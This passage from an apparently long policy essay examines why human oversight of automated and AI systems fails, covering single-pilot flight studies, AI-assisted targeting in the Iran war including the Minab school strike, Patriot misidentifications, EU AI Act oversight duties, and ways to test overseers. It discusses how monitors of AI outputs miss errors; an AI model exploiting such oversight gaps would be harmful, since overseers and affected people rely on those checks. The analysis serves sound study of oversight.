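Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight may fail if controllers' and supervisors' duties are unclear, or if controllers have too much to do. New tools can also disrupt how controllers coordinate with one another. The example describes how oversight could work but doesn't measure how many errors it catches.

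### One pilot at the controls

Having a second pilot is another way to monitor the overseer. European rules require two pilots on commercial jets, but one sometimes flies alone, for example while the other naps for up to 45 minutes and then takes 20 minutes to wake up fully. Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time during cruise, the long middle part of a flight. They call this extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO.

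According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied for approval between 2019 and 2022. The manufacturers argue that modern aircraft are so automated that one pilot can manage the cruise while the other sleeps. In their view, new systems would help by reducing workload and detecting when a pilot becomes unable to fly. Airbus says crews could "better organise their presence in the cockpit". Longer rest might also leave pilots fresher for the landing.

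The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the study's literature reviews, pilot survey and two simulator experiments.

#### Workload

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests of nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one scenario a passenger fell ill and got worse, and in the other the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. Both scenarios began with the captain out of the cockpit and the other pilot flying alone.

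Most pilots coped with the medical emergency. After the hydraulic failure, three of the nine pilots rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10, and one rated it close to zero. Pilots credited the A350's checklists and autopilot, and said the failure would have been much harder to manage in an older aircraft.

One pilot who was alone in the cockpit accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this set off another warning. Another decided to divert to an airport that was closed, and realized the mistake while explaining the decision to the returning captain. A second pilot in the cockpit might have caught either error sooner.

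The procedure barred the returning captain from acting or helping with decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. The captains did not fully follow this rule in five of the nine medical emergencies and six of the nine hydraulic failures. Several pilots called the fixed wait artificial. The captains had been waiting in another room or a coffee bar, not sleeping, so they had less reason to hold back than a pilot who had just woken up. The study also didn't test the same events with two pilots present throughout, so it can't show how much of the workload came from flying alone.

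#### Fatigue

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) report the second experiment in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*. Five crews arrived at three in the morning, and each captain flew an A320 simulator while the first officer slept in the cockpit. In two crews, the first officer rested for the full period and slept for an average of 99 minutes. The captains reported more fatigue and boredom while alone than before or after. Zon and Roelen add that several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

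For the other three crews, an airport closure ended the rest period after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. These crews completed the emergency actions about as fast as the two rested crews. But one first officer did not feel fit to act, so the captain handled the fire alone, with more effort. With three crews in one group and two in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a serious effect of sleep inertia, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes.

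The arrangement also relies on tired pilots to call for help. In the A350 study, pilots worried about waking a colleague for no good reason, especially if that colleague was the captain. They feared the pressure not to wake someone would grow if airlines used the rest periods to schedule longer flights, because ending a rest period early could then mean abandoning the journey. EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026) reports that 24.2% of respondents to a survey commissioned by a pilots' association said they usually kept flying without reporting fatigue that made them unfit for duty. The survey was voluntary, so pilots with strong views about fatigue may have been more likely to answer.

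#### Incapacitation

When a pilot becomes ill or confused, the other pilot can notice. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation as well as a colleague can.

Cabin crew could check on the lone pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next check would come 7.5 minutes later on average. The other pilot would then need 15 minutes to recover from sleep, and could take over about 22 minutes after the illness began. If the illness began just after a check and sleep inertia lasted 35 minutes, the delay would be 50 minutes. Cabin crew might also miss subtle confusion, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

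An autopilot that can keep the aircraft safe for that long makes these delays much less dangerous. The argument for eMCO therefore depends on whether the autopilot would keep working through most other failures and whether the aircraft could stop a confused pilot from interfering with the controls.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves far less time. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask. Zon and Roelen assume that an aircraft approved for eMCO would have a preset protection that begins an emergency descent automatically. But the pilot flying would still need to put on a mask immediately, and the sleeping pilot might lose consciousness when the other needed help.

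Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, but the lone pilot can't leave the seat while the other pilot rests, for up to two and a half hours.

#### Where the proposal stands

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, the evidence was not enough to show that eMCO would be as safe as two-pilot flying. The study did not show that it would be unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems they were developing, so the study could not judge how well those systems would replace a second pilot.

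Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had planned to decide by 2027. It now wants manufacturers to prove their "smart cockpit" systems on flights with two pilots first. This order is sensible because a system that fails to notice a drowsy pilot does less harm when a second pilot is there to help. But success with two pilots won't show how well one pilot copes alone.

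In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined pilots' unions in a campaign against eMCO. The ITF calls the idea cost-cutting in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions have jobs to protect, but Zon and Roelen also say the aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, though they expect little financial benefit unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours.

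Htin (2026) reports in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* that since September 29, the United States has required two pilots for several Cessna Citation jet models that one pilot could previously fly under an exemption.

### AI-assisted strikes in the Iran war

In military targeting, a person may have time to review a strike but no way to undo it. The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the largest recent test of AI in targeting. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

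That is one target every 86 seconds on average, but it does not mean that each target got 86 seconds of review. Several people can review different targets at once, and some may have reviewed targets days or months earlier. If 20 people were reviewing at any moment throughout the 24 hours, they could have spent almost 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets:

20 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 = 28.8.

With two people, the figure would be under three minutes. An outsider judging the quality of the review would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target, what they could see and how often they rejected a target.

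One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Maven reportedly used Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26.

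These accounts could all be partly true. Software can work as designed and still present an old record of a building, and a person can make the final decision by approving that record. Without the official findings, nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether the reviewers had too little time, had the wrong information or ignored a warning.

More time would not solve all of these problems. A reviewer may learn no more from an hour with an outdated record than from a minute, unless they have something to compare it with, such as a recent image or the knowledge of someone familiar with the area. A military could also set a limit beforehand, such as blocking strikes on any building for which it has no recent image. This would delay some legitimate strikes, but it would not depend on a hurried reviewer noticing the date.

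### The Patriot shootdowns

Investigators did publish their findings on older incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both cases, the Patriot system had misidentified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile.

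The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the Tornado appeared on the crew's screen as a radar-seeking missile heading straight for them. The crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The board concluded that the system's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad. It also found that crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training did not focus on recognizing false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

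But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Unlike a driver at a dark intersection, the Patriot crew had no option that was safe whether the machine was right or wrong.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot units had faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real attacks. The Board criticized the largely automatic way the system was operated and called for more involvement by operators.

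More involvement would have helped only if the operators had also received better information and training. A crew that sees the same wrong symbol, gets no identifying signal and has learned to trust the machine will probably approve the same shot.

### Why a longer deadline is not always enough

The Patriot crew's deadline came from the threat they believed they faced. For fixed targets such as buildings, much of the time pressure comes from the pace that commanders choose. They may have good reasons to move fast, since an enemy can move weapons out of a building or use them first. But commanders can slow down or add reviewers, which a crew facing an incoming missile can't do.

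Additional staff help most when they can start work before the deadline. A supervisor can assign another controller to a sector that will be busy in 20 minutes, but a pilot who is asleep when the cabin loses pressure can do little to help. A second reviewer also needs separate information, which two officers looking at the same old image would lack.

An overseer can correct a mistake only while its effects can still be reversed. A controller who gives an aircraft a bad heading can give it a better one until it gets too close to another aircraft. A missile crew may be unable to correct a mistake after firing, so it has to complete its whole review before then.

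An organization can measure how long overseers need to decide by running realistic drills with people who are as tired and busy as they would be at work. The drills should include false alarms as well as real emergencies, because a crew that practices only fast responses may learn to fire at everything the machine labels a threat. If overseers regularly miss the deadline, the organization has to slow the system down or limit what it can do without them.

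## What the law requires and who answers for failures

Realistic drills can show whether overseers act in time, but the European Union's AI Act does not require them. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a head-scan program, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

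The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting system such as Maven.

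### What providers must build in

Article 14 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in full, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

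- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The list covers most of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. It does little about an overseer who is exhausted or does not want to find errors. Some systems also have no safe state to stop in, as San Francisco's stalled robotaxis showed.

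A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

EU or national lawmakers can waive this two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Yet in these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Police might have no time for a second check when a suspect is about to board a train, but that would justify an exception for emergencies, not for all police work.

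How much the extra person adds depends on how the two work together. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, explains that one person can review the other's decision, or both can judge the case without knowing each other's answer, which prevents anchoring. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests independent judgments, but the article does not forbid one checker from seeing the other's answer.

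Checking each match twice also doubles the work. If each check takes two minutes, 300 matches a day take 20 hours of staff time instead of 10. An organization that adds no staff has to halve the time for each check.

### The duty to raise awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe no earlier EU law named one. They see a mismatch between the causes of the bias and the company responsible for addressing it. Article 14 makes the provider responsible, and the provider controls the screen design and the instructions. But tiredness and heavy workloads also contribute to the bias, and the deployer has more control over those.

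Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't comply with Article 14 just by putting a warning about automation bias in the user manual, because the article requires effective oversight. In their view, companies should have to reduce the bias itself. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since a radiologist who understands automation bias still can't tell which of the program's marks are wrong.

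The duty would also be hard to enforce. One wrong approval does not prove automation bias, because a person can make the same mistake unaided. Proving it would usually require a pattern across many decisions, and re-creating the work as an experiment would probably cost too much and take too long. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, such as the time stamp on each decision.

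People sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose provider sets a fairness standard that requires the selection rate for each group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the program invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews, the ratio is 75%, which fails the standard. But an overseer may judge the selection fair, and a court could apply a different standard from both the provider's and the overseer's.

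Some systems that can cause automation bias are exempt from the duty. A provider can decide for itself that a system on the list of sensitive uses is not high-risk. One ground is that the system only examines work a person has already finished and is not meant to influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely on such a system anyway. Pesapane's mammography experiment supports this objection, because radiologists often switched to wrong AI advice even after judging the image themselves.

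### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for deployers. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to believe the system poses a risk to health, safety or basic rights must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

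Companies often treat an organizational chart as sufficient proof that they have assigned an overseer, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person is competent or has time to do it.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many cases an overseer may handle or sets a minimum time for each. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources. Suppose a recruitment company gives one person 600 applications to check in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds for each. A regulator who objected could not cite a numerical limit and would have to argue that the person lacked the "necessary support".

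Regulators could set workload limits for particular jobs, since they already limit pilots' working hours. One limit for every use would make little sense, because checking a field on an invoice takes seconds and reading a CT scan takes minutes.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted in July, postponed the first two dates below and kept the third, which was already in the original Act:

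| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Systems for the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the first two dates. Other systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore use a hiring program released in early 2027 for years without having to meet Article 26.

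Lawmakers attributed the delay partly to late technical standards, which are supposed to tell providers how to comply. Waiting for the standards is understandable, but job applicants go without the protection in the meantime. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles, and the Commission could use them to recommend workloads for particular jobs.

In aviation, the European Union regulation instead requires officials who write rules for AI safety components to take Article 14 into account.

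### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as the refusal of a loan does. The rule covers decisions made with personal data, whether or not the program uses AI. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has consented.

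Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer contributes nothing, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidance that the review must be more than a "token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

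In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that under this ruling, a lender's decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on the score, even if an employee could decide otherwise. A bank could therefore meet its duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

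It is harder to identify evidence that a reviewer decides independently of the machine. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The rate may be that high because officers treated their review as a formality, or because they reviewed carefully and the program was usually right. Better evidence would be that officers looked at information the program lacked and changed the result when that information gave them a reason to.

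The GDPR itself may change. A bill to amend it was still awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

In September 2025 the EDPS described twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, each with a real example. Some concern the machine, such as the belief that it will hand control to a person whenever it meets an unusual case. Others concern the overseers, such as the belief that they know what to do, can do it and want to. The rest concern how people and machines work together, including the beliefs that overseers have real authority and that explanations always help them. In one experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when they were given a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

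Poland's employment offices show how an employer can take away authority that an overseer formally has. From 2014 to 2019, the offices used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the program, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Australia's Robodebt program compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records to find overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but management set targets that favored the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. More training would not have solved this, because the staff were doing what management wanted.

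Overseers may also share their employer's priorities without being given an explicit target. The EDPS cites a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre involving 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

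The EDPS relies on secondhand accounts of these cases, which vary in quality. For instance, its description of failures in an IBM cancer-treatment program comes from a blog post. The EDPS advises organizations to give overseers enough time for each review, but it gives no figures. This advice is not binding because the report does not offer a legal interpretation.

### Testing whether oversight works

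Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether an organization complies with Article 14:

| | Checklist | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Whether overseers have had training and a warning about automation bias, and have a stop button | Whether overseers find wrong outputs and correct them |
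| What it needs | An auditor and the organization's records | Test cases, overseers' time and experts in psychology or user research |
| Main weakness | Oversight that does not work can pass | Results may not apply to another workplace |

Langer and colleagues give no prices, but an invented example indicates how much more time an experiment takes than a checklist. If 20 overseers each check 60 outputs at two minutes per output, the experiment takes 40 hours of their time. If the software is updated four times a year, repeating the experiment after each update would take 160 hours a year. Experts would also have to prepare the cases and analyze the results. An auditor might finish a checklist in a day or two.

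The experiment can reveal failures of oversight that the checklist can't. The testers in Anthropic's coding study could read each command and refuse it, so they would have met several items on a checklist, but few of them refused the dangerous command.

Planting errors in ordinary work is cheaper than running a separate experiment, and security screening already does this. Threat Image Projection adds realistic fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times, and screeners then learn whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends it mainly to keep people attentive, but employers can also use the results to see how many of the fake threats each screener misses.

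Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a pass mark, so somebody still has to choose one. The test should include correct outputs as well as wrong ones, or an overseer could pass by rejecting everything. Testers also can't include an unfair hiring decision in the test unless they agree on what counts as unfair.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. This saves money, but an organization with good paperwork and poor oversight might clearly pass the checklist and so avoid the experiment. For systems that could do the most harm, regulators would do better to require evidence of performance from the start. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose such costly tests on every high-risk system.

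### Legitimizing flawed systems and shifting the blame

Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimize faulty and controversial algorithms, because an agency can adopt one on the assurance that a person will catch its errors. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithm causes. In Green's example of an arrest in Detroit, blame shifted from the technology to the people who had used it.

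The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as she writes in a passage that the EDPS quotes.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Investigators found that distraction had kept the driver from acting in time, but also that Uber's system did too little to ensure proper oversight. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

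Some of that blame was fair, because the driver had working brakes and a duty to watch the road. But Uber had designed a job that required watching for long periods with little to do, which research since Mackworth's had shown people do badly. The recruiter with 48 seconds per application fits Elish's idea more closely, because even a conscientious person could not do that job well.

The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, so an employee who oversees a system does not owe a fine for missing an error. The employer could still discipline that employee, and might cite the required warning about automation bias as evidence that the employee should have known better.

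The EDPS recommends investigating the whole system. If a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures were good enough. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown took this approach.

### The defense of oversight and Green's alternative

Defenders of oversight requirements can reply that these failures show organizations neglecting oversight, not people being incapable of it. The Moscow radiologists, for example, caught every bleed the programs missed. The EDPS holds that oversight can work if overseers have enough time, training and authority, although it cannot make up for a defective system. Green accepts that oversight may improve. Human review can also let someone who was refused a loan appeal to a person, and someone has to be answerable for the decision.

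This is a good reply to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it does not justify any particular system. The success of radiologists in Moscow does not show that overworked advisers in an employment office will catch mistakes. The claim that oversight rules legitimize bad systems is harder to test, because we would need to know whether agencies would have rejected those systems without the rules.

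Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they were approved.

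Someone who claims that automation bias led to a wrong decision now has to find evidence after the harm, often from a single case. Green's proposal would instead require the agency to have evidence before the system affected anyone. If Poland's employment offices had tested the program with advisers working under their usual caseloads and managers, they might have discovered that advisers rarely overrode it.

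The tests and public review in the proposal take time, and the delay harms people if the existing process is worse than the algorithm. A majority might also approve a system that treats a minority unfairly. The EDPS therefore wants to ban systems that violate fundamental rights and to require public evaluation and approval, in addition to human oversight, for the rest. The proposal covers only government, so private employers and hospitals would need a similar rule.

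A good test result from before launch can also go out of date. Reviewers of AI-written code in public software projects approved more of it as they gained experience, possibly because they checked less carefully. An agency would therefore have to repeat its tests while the system was in use, with overseers who had been doing the job for months.
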